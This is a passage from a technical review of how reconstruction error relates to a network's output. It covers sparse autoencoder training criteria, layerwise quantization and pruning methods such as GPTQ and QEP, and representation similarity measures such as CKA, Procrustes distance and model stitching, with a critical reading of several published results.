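R gives weak directions more relative weight than squared error does. Let σ² be the total squared size of the activations along one direction, and let c be the strength of the ridge penalty. Omitting that direction adds σ² to the squared error but (σ²/(σ² + c))² to R. With c = 1, omitting a direction with σ² = 100 adds 100 to the squared error and 0.98 to R, while omitting one with σ² = 1 adds 1 and 0.25. Omitting a stronger direction still increases R more, so if the only restriction is on the number of directions, minimizing R keeps the same directions as minimizing squared error.

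To protect a particular weak direction, the researcher has to choose targets that depend on it. In a test on artificial data, Deshpande did this for a set of weak features and reduced the distortion of their readouts by 25 per cent without visibly worsening the reconstruction.

For GPT-2 Small he used random targets and chose γ from shorter runs, taking the smallest value that cut the average distortion by at least 10 per cent while keeping the squared error within 1 per cent of an ordinary SAE's. Each SAE training step took 21 per cent longer. As described earlier, the effect on the frozen network was small and mixed. Karvonen's fine-tune reduced the damage to predictions much more. The models and measures differ, but the comparison suggests that preserving random readouts is a weak substitute for running the later layers.

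### Choosing components by their effect

All these methods change both the features and the criterion, so the criterion's effect is hard to isolate. Bernas and colleagues held the features fixed. They used four standard methods, such as singular value decomposition, to split the activations of seven small language models into components. They gave each component a weight between 0 and 1 and penalized the sum of the weights. In one version, they chose the weights to minimize the activation error, and in another, to minimize the KL divergence after running the later layers. The table gives medians on held-out text.

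| Weights chosen by | Share of components kept | Squared error relative to the mean activation | KL relative to the original cross-entropy | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation error | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
| Output | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.020 | 0.80 |

Selection by output kept only a fifteenth of the components but changed the predictions little. Its squared error was 0.959, or an FVE of about 0.04, so by the usual measure the reconstructions were hardly better than always returning the mean activation.

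The result does not show that selection by output is better at every size. Both versions used the same penalty on the weights, but squared error and KL divergence are on different scales, so the penalty may have been more severe for the version that used KL divergence. In 93 per cent of the matched comparisons, one version kept fewer components and the other preserved the output better. The tests also used only one token position per text. If the other positions kept their original activations, attention could have restored some of the missing information.

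Influential components could also be found without selecting them by output. Bernas and colleagues scored each component's influence by the squared gradient of the loss with respect to its weight. The components chosen by output had a large share of the total score, but an equal number chosen by their average squared size in the activations had slightly more.

### Reconstructions that predict better than the original

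The goal so far has been to stay close to the original predictions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report reconstructions that lower the cross-entropy below that of the unmodified model. ScopeSAE chooses a different layer for each token. For every candidate layer it computes

s = h · ∇ ln p(next token)

where the gradient is with respect to the activation h at that layer. A high score suggests that setting h to zero would make the next token much less likely. After rescaling the scores, the method takes the layer with the highest one, and a single TopK SAE learns to reconstruct the selected activations. Its training loss is ordinary relative squared error, so the output affects only the choice of layer.

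Zeng and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 64 active features:

| | Change in cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 |
| TopK SAE at layer 11 | +0.10 | 109 |

The divergences are probably sums over sequences of 512 tokens, in which case a divergence of 495 is about 1 nat per token. ScopeSAE's squared error was also nearly twice the TopK SAE's.

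A reconstruction that predicts better than the original model must differ from it, because the cross-entropy can't change unless the probabilities do. On text that the original model generates, the reconstruction must do worse, by exactly the KL divergence. An explanation based on ScopeSAE's features would therefore describe a somewhat different predictor. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high divergence to sharper predictions of the correct token, but such an improvement can come with much less divergence. If the correct token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, the cross-entropy falls by 0.18 and the KL divergence is only 0.02.

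Their explanation is that the SAE removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction. The removed part was almost perpendicular to the gradient, and restoring its perpendicular component raised the cross-entropy by 0.33. But to first order, a perpendicular change doesn't affect the next token's probability. The 0.33 increase must come from higher-order effects, so the gradient at the original activation doesn't explain why the removal helps.

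The KL fine-tune doesn't show what caused the improvement either. Pulling the predictions back towards the original model would remove any improvement, whatever its cause, even a measurement error. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless regard the loss of the improvement as evidence for their mechanism.

Using the next token to choose the layer could also leak the answer into the test. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, the cross-entropy still fell by 0.21. They also applied the selection rule to separate SAEs for each layer, which raised the cross-entropy by 0.08, so choosing the layer is not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

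The choice of layer could still leak information about the next token in a subtler way. The method computes all scores in one backward pass. If that pass sums the objective over the whole text, the score at one position also depends on predictions at later positions, which the model makes after reading the token it is supposed to predict at the earlier one. A choice among nine layers can convey up to ln 9, or 2.2 nats, far more than the gain of 0.20. Recomputing each choice from a text that ends at the current position would rule out this leak.

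The unmodified models' loss also needs checking. Zeng and colleagues split the change in cross-entropy by whether the original model's top prediction was right (−0.44) or wrong (+0.14). For the average to be −0.20, about 59 per cent of the predictions must have been right. Yet the cross-entropy after reconstruction was 3.78 in their intervention test, so the original model's was near 3.98 if the text was the same. The wrongly predicted tokens would then need an average loss of roughly 8 to 10 nats, not far below the 11.8 of a uniform guess. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the reported improvement was 1.15 nats, which divides the perplexity by about three. That is a suspiciously large gain from discarding information. Measuring the unmodified models' loss independently would show whether it is real.

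Even a real gain may come simply from making every prediction more confident, which would explain better results on tokens the model already predicts correctly and worse results on the others. Multiplying all the original logits by a constant above 1 has this effect without any SAE. If the best constant lowers the cross-entropy as much as ScopeSAE does, we can learn little about its features from the improvement.

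## Layer-by-layer error in quantized and pruned networks

Running all the later layers at every training step is practical for an SAE, but computationally demanding when adjusting the language model's own weights. Most quantization and pruning methods therefore work on one layer at a time and are designed to keep its output close to the original.

### The layerwise objective

Let W be a layer's weight matrix, and let the columns of X be the inputs that the layer receives on some sample text, the calibration data. A compression method looks for new weights W' that minimize

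‖WX − W'X‖²

The choice is limited to matrices of a certain kind, such as those with 4-bit entries or with half their entries equal to zero. The squared length of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

The layer's squared error depends on the calibration data X only through the matrix C = XXᵀ. If compression changes one row of W by q, the squared error for that row is qᵀCq, so the error is small if the inputs have only small components in the direction of q. For example, suppose a row has the weights (1, 1) and the calibration inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Replacing the weights with (2, 0) removes one weight and still gives the correct outputs, 2 and 4.

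GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, takes advantage of this by rounding the weights of a row in sequence and adjusting the remaining ones after each step. Keung and colleagues give the rule. If rounding changes weight i by p, the best change to the whole row is

p · C⁻¹eᵢ / (C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Take two inputs with a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If rounding raises the first weight by 0.3, the rule lowers the second by 0.24, and the mean squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.03. Rounding the second weight then adds some error back.

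This problem takes little computation to solve. It needs no labels, because the original layer supplies the targets, and no gradients from later layers. Every row shares the same matrix C, which has only as many rows as the layer has inputs. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Dong, Chen and Pan, 2017) points out that treating all the weights of the image classifier VGG-16 together would require a matrix with 133 million rows and columns.

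### A bound on the final error

Dong and colleagues also proved that the layers' errors limit the error of the final output. Their theorem covers networks of fully connected layers with ReLU. Let εₖ be the root-mean-square error in the output of layer k, before ReLU, when the layer has its pruned weights but still receives its original input. Let Nₖ be the Frobenius norm of the pruned weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For L layers,

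final error ≤ Σₖ εₖ · Nₖ₊₁Nₖ₊₂⋯N_L

The error of the last layer has a factor of 1.

For example, suppose a network has three layers, each of which adds an error of 0.1, and that N₂ = 3 and N₃ = 2. Layer 2 can enlarge the error from layer 1 to at most 0.3 and adds 0.1, for a total of 0.4. Layer 3 can double this to 0.8 and adds another 0.1, so the final error is at most 0.9. Halving layer 1's error would lower this bound by 0.3, while halving layer 3's error would lower it by only 0.05.

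In wide networks, these factors become too large to be useful. A layer that copies 4,096 coordinates unchanged doesn't enlarge any error, but its Frobenius norm is 64. Ten such layers after an error would give it a factor of 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸. The general Lipschitz bound uses spectral norms, which are all 1 here, but it is also usually far too loose for deep networks. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) describes more recent bounds for quantized networks that follow the error's path more closely by keeping a separate norm for each layer instead of one worst-case norm for the whole network.

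Dong and colleagues reply that large factors are harmless because the activations grow by the same product, so the relative error stays about the same. This would be true if every layer stretched its activations by its full Frobenius norm. The copying layer doesn't stretch them at all, so the bound on that layer's relative error is as loose as the bound on the error itself.

Their experiments are more persuasive than the bound. When they kept 11 per cent of the weights in the image classifier AlexNet, its error rate rose from 43.3 to 50.0 per cent before any retraining. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised it to 76.1 per cent.

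They also compared their method with Net-Trim, an earlier layerwise method, by pruning only the middle layer of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits:

| Method | Weights kept | Relative error of the layer | Digits misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-Trim | 19% | 0.13 | 13.2% |
| Net-Trim | 7.4% | 0.62 | 28.5% |
| Net-Trim | 4.2% | 0.71 | 47.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | 7.4% | 0.37 | 4.6% |
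| Dong and colleagues | 3.8% | 0.71 | 10.8% |
| Dong and colleagues | 3.4% | 0.70 | 11.3% |

Within each method, a clearly larger layer error came with more mistakes, but layer error doesn't reliably predict which method will make more mistakes, and the same is true of different kinds of SAE. At a relative error of 0.71, Net-Trim misclassified more than four times as many digits.

### Predicting perplexity from weight errors

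The best case for local error comes from Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*. According to their theorem, if the errors are small enough,

perplexity after ≈ perplexity before + Σ aₗtₗ²

where the sum runs over the layers. Here tₗ² is the average squared error of layer l's weights divided by their squared size, and aₗ is a constant that depends on the layer but not on the quantization method.

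The theorem has three assumptions:

- The original weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, so small changes have no first-order effect. Rounding that is correct on average makes this assumption unnecessary.
- Perplexity is a smooth function of the weights near that minimum.
- Errors in different layers don't interact, and within a layer, errors of the same size do equal damage in every direction.

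The last assumption is surprising, because errors in an activation have very unequal effects, but Malinovskii and colleagues report that it holds approximately in language models. The assumption probably also matters less for their quantization method, HIGGS, which randomly rotates the weights before rounding. The rotation should spread the rounding errors over many directions, so the result would depend mainly on the average sensitivity.

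For Llama 3.1 8B, quantized with HIGGS to between 2 and 8 bits per weight, the formula predicted perplexity close to the measured values above about 3 bits. Below that, the quantization errors were too large for the formula to hold, and its predictions diverged from the measurements.

To estimate each layer's constant aₗ, they add random noise of 15 sizes to that layer alone and fit the rise in perplexity. A version that needs no text from a dataset uses KL divergence on random tokens instead. The constants show which layers need more bits. Suppose two equally large layers have constants of 16 and 1, and the squared error tₗ² is 0.01 for both, so perplexity rises by 0.17. Adding a bit roughly quarters a layer's squared error, and removing one roughly quadruples it. Moving one bit per weight from the less sensitive layer to the more sensitive one therefore changes the rise to 16 × 0.0025 +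 1 × 0.04 = 0.08. Perplexity improves even though the unweighted sum of the squared errors more than doubles.

Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B to 3.25 bits with the same precision in every layer raised its perplexity from 5.61 to 7.11 with HIGGS's two-dimensional grid. Choosing the bits by layer raised it to only 6.39. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) cites a similar approach to quantizing activations that keeps higher precision only in layers where changes in the residual stream make the network more sensitive.

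The theorem is about errors in the weights, not in a layer's output, and Malinovskii and colleagues state that it has no direct bearing on the objective that GPTQ minimizes. GPTQ reduces output error by allowing larger weight errors than rounding to the nearest value would cause, so the theorem's formula would make it look worse than such rounding on the same grid.

### Pruning and quantizing the same layer

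Engineers often combine pruning and quantization, and the order matters. *Effective Interplay Between Sparsity and Quantization* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the smallest weights are pruned first, the combined weight error never exceeds the sum of the two separate errors, whereas it can exceed that sum when quantization comes first.

Suppose a method keeps the larger of two weights, 3.4 and 2.6, and rounds to whole numbers. If it prunes first, it removes 2.6 and rounds 3.4 to 3, for a total absolute error of 2.6 + 0.4 = 3.0. If it rounds first, both weights become 3, and breaking the tie by deleting the weight that was originally 3.4 gives a total error of 3.4 + 0.4 = 3.8. This is more than the sum of the errors from pruning alone (2.6) and rounding alone (0.8), which is 3.4.

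Even when a network is pruned and quantized in the better order, small weight errors don't guarantee a small output error, because each layer multiplies its weights by activations that may also have rounding errors. In tests on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, Harma and colleagues found that this combination could still cause up to 13 per cent additional error in perplexity.

### Overfitting the calibration data

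In the earlier example, the weights (2, 0) reproduce the outputs of (1, 1) exactly on both calibration inputs, but on a new input of (3, 1) they give 6 instead of 4. A layerwise method can make this kind of mistake whenever its calibration inputs are too few or too similar.

Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models*, found this problem in LLaMA-7B. They removed half of its weights with three pruning methods, then adjusted the remaining weights to reproduce the original outputs on 256 texts of 1,024 tokens from the web dataset C4. They did this for single layers, for whole transformer blocks, and for overlapping pairs of blocks. In some versions, each block received its input from the original model and not from the pruned blocks before it. These are the results for the pruning method Wanda:

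| Unit of reconstruction | Source of the inputs | Final error on calibration texts | Average perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Pruned model | 3.56 | 9.77 | 54.2% |
| Block | Pruned model | 1.33 | 9.02 | 55.1% |
| Block | Original model | 0.51 | 8.83 | 56.2% |
| Pairs of blocks | Original model | 0.38 | 9.18 | 55.9% |

At first, predictions improved as error fell. Reconstructing pairs of blocks then reduced the error by another quarter but made perplexity and accuracy worse. Perplexity also rose at this step for the other two pruning methods. With SparseGPT, reconstructing single layers gave the best accuracy of all, 55.5 per cent, although its final error was nearly eight times that of reconstructing pairs of blocks.

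The error on new text confirms the overfitting. When Shin and colleagues switched Wanda from blocks to pairs, the error on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 2.23 to 2.48. WikiText-2 differs from web text, so the change of source could explain some of the increase, but perplexity on held-out C4 text rose too. In the much smaller OPT-125M, the error fell on both calibration and test data.

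Shin and colleagues reduced the overfitting by generating additional calibration text with the original model. Using more of this text lowered both test error and perplexity. The generated text is probably closer to the model's training data than 256 texts from one dataset, though some of it was far from normal English.

### A better layer and a worse model

Overfitting can't explain every failure, because a lower error can come with worse predictions on the same tokens. Hoshi, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) found two such cases while studying sparse attention, described in *Counterexamples to Local Reconstruction Gain as a Proxy for Final Fidelity*.

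Sparse attention saves time on long texts by attending to only a few earlier tokens for each new one. In Hoshi and colleagues' experiments with prompts of 65,536 tokens, the model attended to the first 4 tokens, the last 64, the 16 others with the highest attention scores, and everything it had generated. Residual completion then estimates what the omitted tokens would have contributed and adds the estimate to the attention output. Hoshi and colleagues tested a learned estimator, Top-K+φ, and one that needs no training, RESA.

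They measured the local gain at one layer as

g = 1 − ‖o − o_c‖² / ‖o − o_s‖²

where o is the output of full attention, o_s that of sparse attention and o_c that of sparse attention with completion. All three came from the same inputs. A value of 0.3 means that completion removed 30 per cent of the squared error. They took the median over the measured tokens of each prompt and then averaged over prompts. The final gain is the decrease in KL divergence from the model with full attention, so a negative value means that completion made the predictions worse.

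Hoshi and colleagues first screened 36 combinations of layer, estimator and task in two Qwen3 models, adding completion at only one layer each time. In 26 combinations, the local gain was clearly positive. The final gain was clearly negative in five of these, and two of the five remained after a correction for the number of comparisons. Both came from Qwen3-0.6B summarizing legal cases. They then measured these two again, on the 50 original prompts and on 50 new ones:

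| Estimator and layer | Prompts | Local gain | Final gain | Prompts with better layer output and worse predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K+φ, layer 15 | Original | 0.383 | −0.0153 | 41 of 50 |
| Top-K+φ, layer 15 | New | 0.345 | −0.0222 | 43 of 50 |
| RESA, layer 23 | Original | 0.104 | −0.0029 | 43 of 50 |
| RESA, layer 23 | New | 0.097 | −0.0027 | 38 of 50 |

Hoshi and colleagues tested whether the model simply works better when that layer's attention is sparse. Their exact-restoration control used full attention at the chosen layer and left every other layer sparse. On the original prompts, removing the layer's whole error in this way lowered the final KL divergence by 4.7 per cent at layer 15 and 3.1 per cent at layer 23, whereas completion, which removed only part of the error, had raised it by 4.6 and 0.9 per cent.

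Completion may have shortened the error vector but turned it towards a direction to which the later layers are more sensitive, whereas exact restoration leaves no error. Hoshi and colleagues did not establish whether this happened or which later component was responsible.

The evidence for the two cases is not equally strong. For Top-K+φ on the new prompts, the local gain was clearly positive only by the median. Its average over all tokens was not distinguishable from zero, so completion may have helped on most tokens and done serious damage on a few. With RESA, total squared error clearly fell on both sets of prompts, but the harm to the predictions was very small.

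The study also can't show how common such reversals are, because Hoshi and colleagues selected the two cases from a larger set. In a later test of RESA in Qwen3-8B, one of 18 combinations made the final predictions clearly worse and seven made them clearly better. When they used completion at every layer of two Llama models, all 12 conditions improved both locally and at the output.

Local error was still useful for finding bad layers. Hoshi and colleagues ran completion on general text, turned it off wherever the local gain was negative, and tested the result on other tasks. In the Qwen models, this gave better final predictions than unmodified completion in 11 of 12 comparisons. But it was clearly better than sparse attention alone in only three cases and clearly worse in five.

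### Compensating for inherited errors

Layerwise methods usually compress the layers in order, so by the time they reach a later layer, its input has already changed from X to some X'. Comparing WX' with W'X' teaches the layer to reproduce its original response to the wrong input. Arai and Ichikawa proposed a correction in 2025 called quantization error propagation (QEP), which minimizes

‖WX − W'X'‖²

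instead. The layer now has to produce its original output from the changed input. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, writes the corrected weights, before rounding, as

W + αW(X − X')X'ᵀ(X'X'ᵀ)⁻¹

where α sets the strength of the correction between 0 and 1. If a weight of 2 originally received an input of 1 and now receives 0.8, full correction raises the weight to 2.5, which restores the output of 2.

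Guo proves that this helps on average in networks without nonlinear functions, provided that each rounding error has a mean of zero whatever happened in the earlier layers, and that the correction doesn't change how the errors vary. For two layers with a single weight each, w₁ and w₂, and an input x, the mean squared error of the output is

x²v((1 − α)²w₂² + w₁² + v)

where v is the variance of the rounding errors. With x = w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v = 0.01, the error is 0.0201 without correction, 0.0126 at half strength and 0.0101 at full strength. Half strength already gives three quarters of the benefit.

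Without these conditions, correction can increase the output error. In the example with the weight of 2, suppose rounding raises the weight by 0.5. Without correction, the weight becomes 2.5 and the output is exactly right, because the rounding error cancels the inherited one. With full correction, the same rounding error gives a weight of 3 and an output of 2.4. Arai and Ichikawa had published a guarantee that compensation doesn't increase the final error when the rounding errors are the same with and without it. Guo refutes this with a counterexample of two linear layers. Real rounding errors change when the weights change, but Guo also constructs a four-level quantizer with which the compensated network has the larger output error, even though every layer's solution is optimal.

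With ReLU, the correction can also increase the error in a unit's output while reducing the error before ReLU. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 and originally received the inputs −2 and 1 on two texts, so its outputs after ReLU were 0 and 1. If quantizing the earlier layers changes the −2 to −1, these outputs stay the same. The correction still raises the weight to 1.5, because this reduces the total squared error before ReLU from 1 to 0.5. The output on the first text remains 0, but the output on the second rises from 1 to 1.5.

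A corrected weight may also fall outside the range that the quantized format can store. In one of Guo's examples, full-strength correction therefore raises a layer's mean squared error from 1.125 to 1.875, while half-strength correction lowers it to about 0.94.

In his experiments on two 8-billion-parameter language models quantized to 4 bits, correcting at half strength was better than not correcting for every model, text and random draw. A better strength was hard to find. No rule for choosing the strength consistently did better than a layerwise rule, and a strength that lowered the whole network's loss on the data used to choose it did not reliably lower the loss on new text.

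### Taking the later layers into account

QEP corrects for what happened before a layer. Other methods change the objective to include what happens after it. Lucas and Mazumder (2024), in *Preserving Deep Representations in One-Shot Pruning*, compare the original and pruned activations at the layer itself and after each of the next K operations:

Σₖ ‖Yₗ₊ₖ − Y'ₗ₊ₖ‖², for k from 0 to K

Here Yₗ₊ₖ and Y'ₗ₊ₖ are the activations k operations after layer l, computed with that layer's original and pruned weights, respectively. If K = 0, this is the ordinary layerwise objective. A larger K takes more computation because every step needs gradients through the extra operations, but only the weights of one layer change.

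In two image classifiers, accuracy on new images improved as K increased. With one in four weights left in the ResNet50 classifier, accuracy fell by 1.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 and by 9.4 per cent on the larger ImageNet set, compared with 7.6 and 29.4 per cent for the best earlier method of this kind. Matching activations further into the network did not cause the overfitting that Shin and colleagues saw. One plausible reason is that Shin and colleagues adjusted more weights at once by pairing blocks, whereas Lucas and Mazumder fit the same weights to more activations.

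Keung and colleagues use a cheaper approach based on the Jacobian of the later layers. They keep GPTQ's way of adjusting the remaining weights but replace C with

C + αsH

where H is another version of C that gives more weight to calibration inputs at which the network's output is more sensitive. The constant s puts the two matrices on a similar scale, and α sets the influence of H. In 100 small random networks, choosing α separately for each one reduced the average output error by 14 to 18 per cent, depending on the number of quantization levels. Using the same α for all of them did not reliably help.

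They then quantized four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to 3 and 4 bits. Including H lowered the squared error of the logits and raised next-token accuracy in all 24 comparisons, and it lowered perplexity in 21. The benefit was greater at 3 bits. In Llama-2-7B with randomly rotated weights, including H lowered perplexity from 9.12 to 8.70 at 3 bits, but only from 7.45 to 7.43 at 4 bits.

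Even ranking two compressed models by the squared error of their logits can give the wrong order, because part of that error may be harmless. Two 4-bit versions of GPT-2 had squared logit errors of 57.7 and 28.1, but the one with the larger error had better perplexity (98.3 against 100.0) and higher next-token accuracy.

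## Similar representations and similar outputs across different networks

Engineers can compare a compressed layer with the original one coordinate at a time. That comparison doesn't work for two networks that started training from different random weights, because what one network stores in coordinate 5, the other may store in coordinate 212 or spread over many coordinates. Subtracting one activation from the other would give a large error even if both held the same information.

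Any comparison of representations has to ignore some differences. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates: coordinate order, rotations and reflections, overall scale, a constant shift, and any invertible linear map. The next layer's weights could undo any invertible linear map, so it seems reasonable to ignore them all. However, if a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are test inputs, doing so makes almost any two representations count as equivalent. Many researchers prefer measures that ignore rotations but not all linear maps.

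### CKA and Procrustes distance

Let A and B hold the activations of two networks on the same n inputs, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, is

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The matrix AAᵀ lists the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between this matrix and BBᵀ. It equals 1 if the two networks agree, up to scale, on how every input relates to every other.

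Procrustes distance looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings the two sets of activations closest together. After scaling A and B to length 1, it is the smallest possible value of

‖B − AR‖²

and lies between 0 and 2. Both measures ignore rotations, reflections, constant shifts and overall scale.

CKA and Procrustes distance differ in how much weight they give to directions with little variation. Suppose representation A varies along three directions with singular values of 10, 3 and 3, and representation B is a copy without the two weaker directions. B has lost 15 per cent of the variance, but CKA is still 0.992 because it depends on the squares of the singular values. The difference is easier to notice in the Procrustes distance, which is 0.16.

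CKA can also be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual estimator inflates scores in small samples and recommends an unbiased version. For example, two sets of independent random activations with 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs have an expected CKA of about 4,096/5,096, or 0.8, because in so many dimensions the activations for any two inputs are nearly perpendicular in both sets.

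### Testing the scores against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. They took the last-layer activations of BERT, a language model with 768 coordinates per activation, and deleted their principal components, starting with the weakest. To see what information remained, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognize the sentiment of a sentence. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a score more than retraining BERT from a different random start did.

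CKA detected the damage only after 97 per cent of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50 per cent). Procrustes distance detected it at about 85 per cent deletion, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent. A third measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), averages the correlations between matched directions in the two representations. It detected the damage at about 55 per cent deletion, but it also rated the seventh layers of two separately trained BERT models as less similar to each other than to any other layer of their own model.

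Ding and colleagues then checked whether models with a larger distance between their representations also differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for language models.

| What varied | Measure of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
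| Random start of fine-tuning | Model's accuracy on misleading sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Model's accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of both training stages | Model's accuracy on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The correlations are high for probes, which the researchers fitted separately to each representation, but much lower for the models' own answers on unfamiliar kinds of text. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models differed less in accuracy on antonyms and numbers than on misleading sentences. Even so, it gives little reason to infer a model's behaviour from any of these scores.

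Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three, and Ding and colleagues recommended it, but a later replication weakened that recommendation. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran similar tests on image classifiers trained on three datasets. When they varied the random start and the layer, the rank correlation for Procrustes distance ranged from 0.99 in one setting to statistically insignificant in another. Scaling may explain some of the disagreement, since Ding and colleagues first divide each representation by its length and Balogh and Jelasity's definition omits this step.

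### Changing CKA without changing the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a few activations can make CKA collapse. They compare a set of activations with a copy in which some of the points have moved a distance c in one direction. Let S be the points that stay put and ρ their share of the total. As c grows, linear CKA approaches

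ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) · √P

where x is an original activation and P is the participation ratio of the activations' variance, a count of how many directions hold it. The formula holds for large and small groups, and moving all points but one is equivalent, after centering, to moving that one point the other way. With 10,000 inputs, P = 100 and an outlier of typical length, CKA falls to about 0.001 although 9,999 activations are identical.

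Moving a hidden layer's activations doesn't change the network's output if the direction of the move is perpendicular to the next layer's weights. Davari and colleagues moved the activations for a whole class of images in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and moved activations dropped to almost zero, but the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

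Davari and colleagues also retrained the network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent originally, 85.5 per cent after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4 per cent after they made them look different. They could even make the chart of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree. Nearly constant accuracy doesn't prove that individual predictions stayed the same. Davari and colleagues also acknowledge that many of these changes may not arise in ordinary training. In the retrained network, however, part of one class had moved far away from the rest, as in the theorem, although they had not specified how the network should change its CKA.

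### Model stitching

A more direct test is to see whether one network can use the other's activations. In model stitching, researchers join the first part of one network to the second part of another. Write h₁ for the layers of the first network up to the chosen point, and h₂ and g₂ for the layers of the second network before and after it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
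2. Run the first network on an input x to get h₁(x).
3. Apply a fitted map T, usually a matrix plus a constant. Image networks use the same map at every position in the image, and transformers use the same map for every token.
4. Run the rest of the second network, which gives g₂(T(h₁(x))).

The result is usually the stitched network's accuracy divided by the second network's. The test is the same as substitution within one network, except that the approximation of h₂(x) comes from another model.

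The map between the two networks is essential. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, first joined pairs of image classifiers without one. For two architectures with ten classes, the cross-entropy from the second network's predictions averaged 4.7 and 7.0 nats, far worse than the 2.3 nats of a uniform guess.

They then compared two ways of fitting T. Direct matching minimizes the activation error ‖T(h₁(x)) − h₂(x)‖² by least squares, without running g₂. Task loss matching runs g₂ and trains T to reproduce the second network's predictions. (Training on the correct labels gave much the same results.)

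With the task-fitted map, stitched ResNet-20 classifiers were nearly as accurate as the originals at most layers and kept 80 per cent of the original accuracy at the worst layer. The least-squares map worked well at many layers but failed badly at several others, even though it has the smallest activation error of any linear map on the data used to fit it.

Csiszárik and colleagues also tracked the fit during training, starting from the least-squares map. As the predictions improved, the map explained less of the variance in the target activations, and CKA tended to fall too. Explained variance was bound to fall because the least-squares map was already the best fit, but the experiment showed that moving away from that fit improved the output.

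An unrestricted linear map fits each coordinate of the target separately, so improving the fit to one coordinate doesn't worsen the fit to another. But reducing its error on some inputs can increase its error on others, and least squares gives no extra weight to errors on images near a decision boundary. A map of limited rank can also capture only some directions. At ranks 4, 8 and 16, the task-fitted maps again did better, which suggests that the directions with the most variance were not always the most useful.

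In another test, they stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy. Stitched pairs of different ResNets averaged 0.92, so by this score the network was less similar to itself than different networks typically were to each other.

### What a successful stitch shows

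A task-fitted map may succeed by giving the second network activations it would never produce itself. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with ten ResNet-18 classifiers and ten small vision transformers. They trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from those caused by unrelated images. The detectors could usually distinguish the output of task-fitted maps from normal activations, often perfectly, even though the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations it produced looked normal.

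They also checked how often each score ranked the correct layer as most similar. Within one network, a layer's correct match is itself, and between two networks it is the layer at the same position.

| Score | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Stitching, least-squares map | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
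| Stitching, task-fitted map | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

Some of the task-fitted map's failures may be due to a ceiling effect. If almost every pair of layers can be stitched with close to full accuracy, tiny differences decide which pair ranks highest. The unusual activations are a more serious problem. SAEs trained only on the output have a similar problem, since they can match the original network's predictions with activations far from the original ones.

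Balogh and Jelasity conclude that task-fitted stitching is better at showing that two representations are incompatible. If even a map trained on the task fails, the second network probably can't use the first one's activations through any map of that kind. They prefer the least-squares map for showing similarity. Its accuracy had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with probe accuracy across all their settings. This comparison somewhat favours stitching, because both accuracies are measured on the same task.

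*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching and CKA on inputs constructed to give the first network the same activations as ordinary test images. On these inputs, CKA sometimes differed a lot from the similarity found by stitching.

### Usable information and frozen readouts

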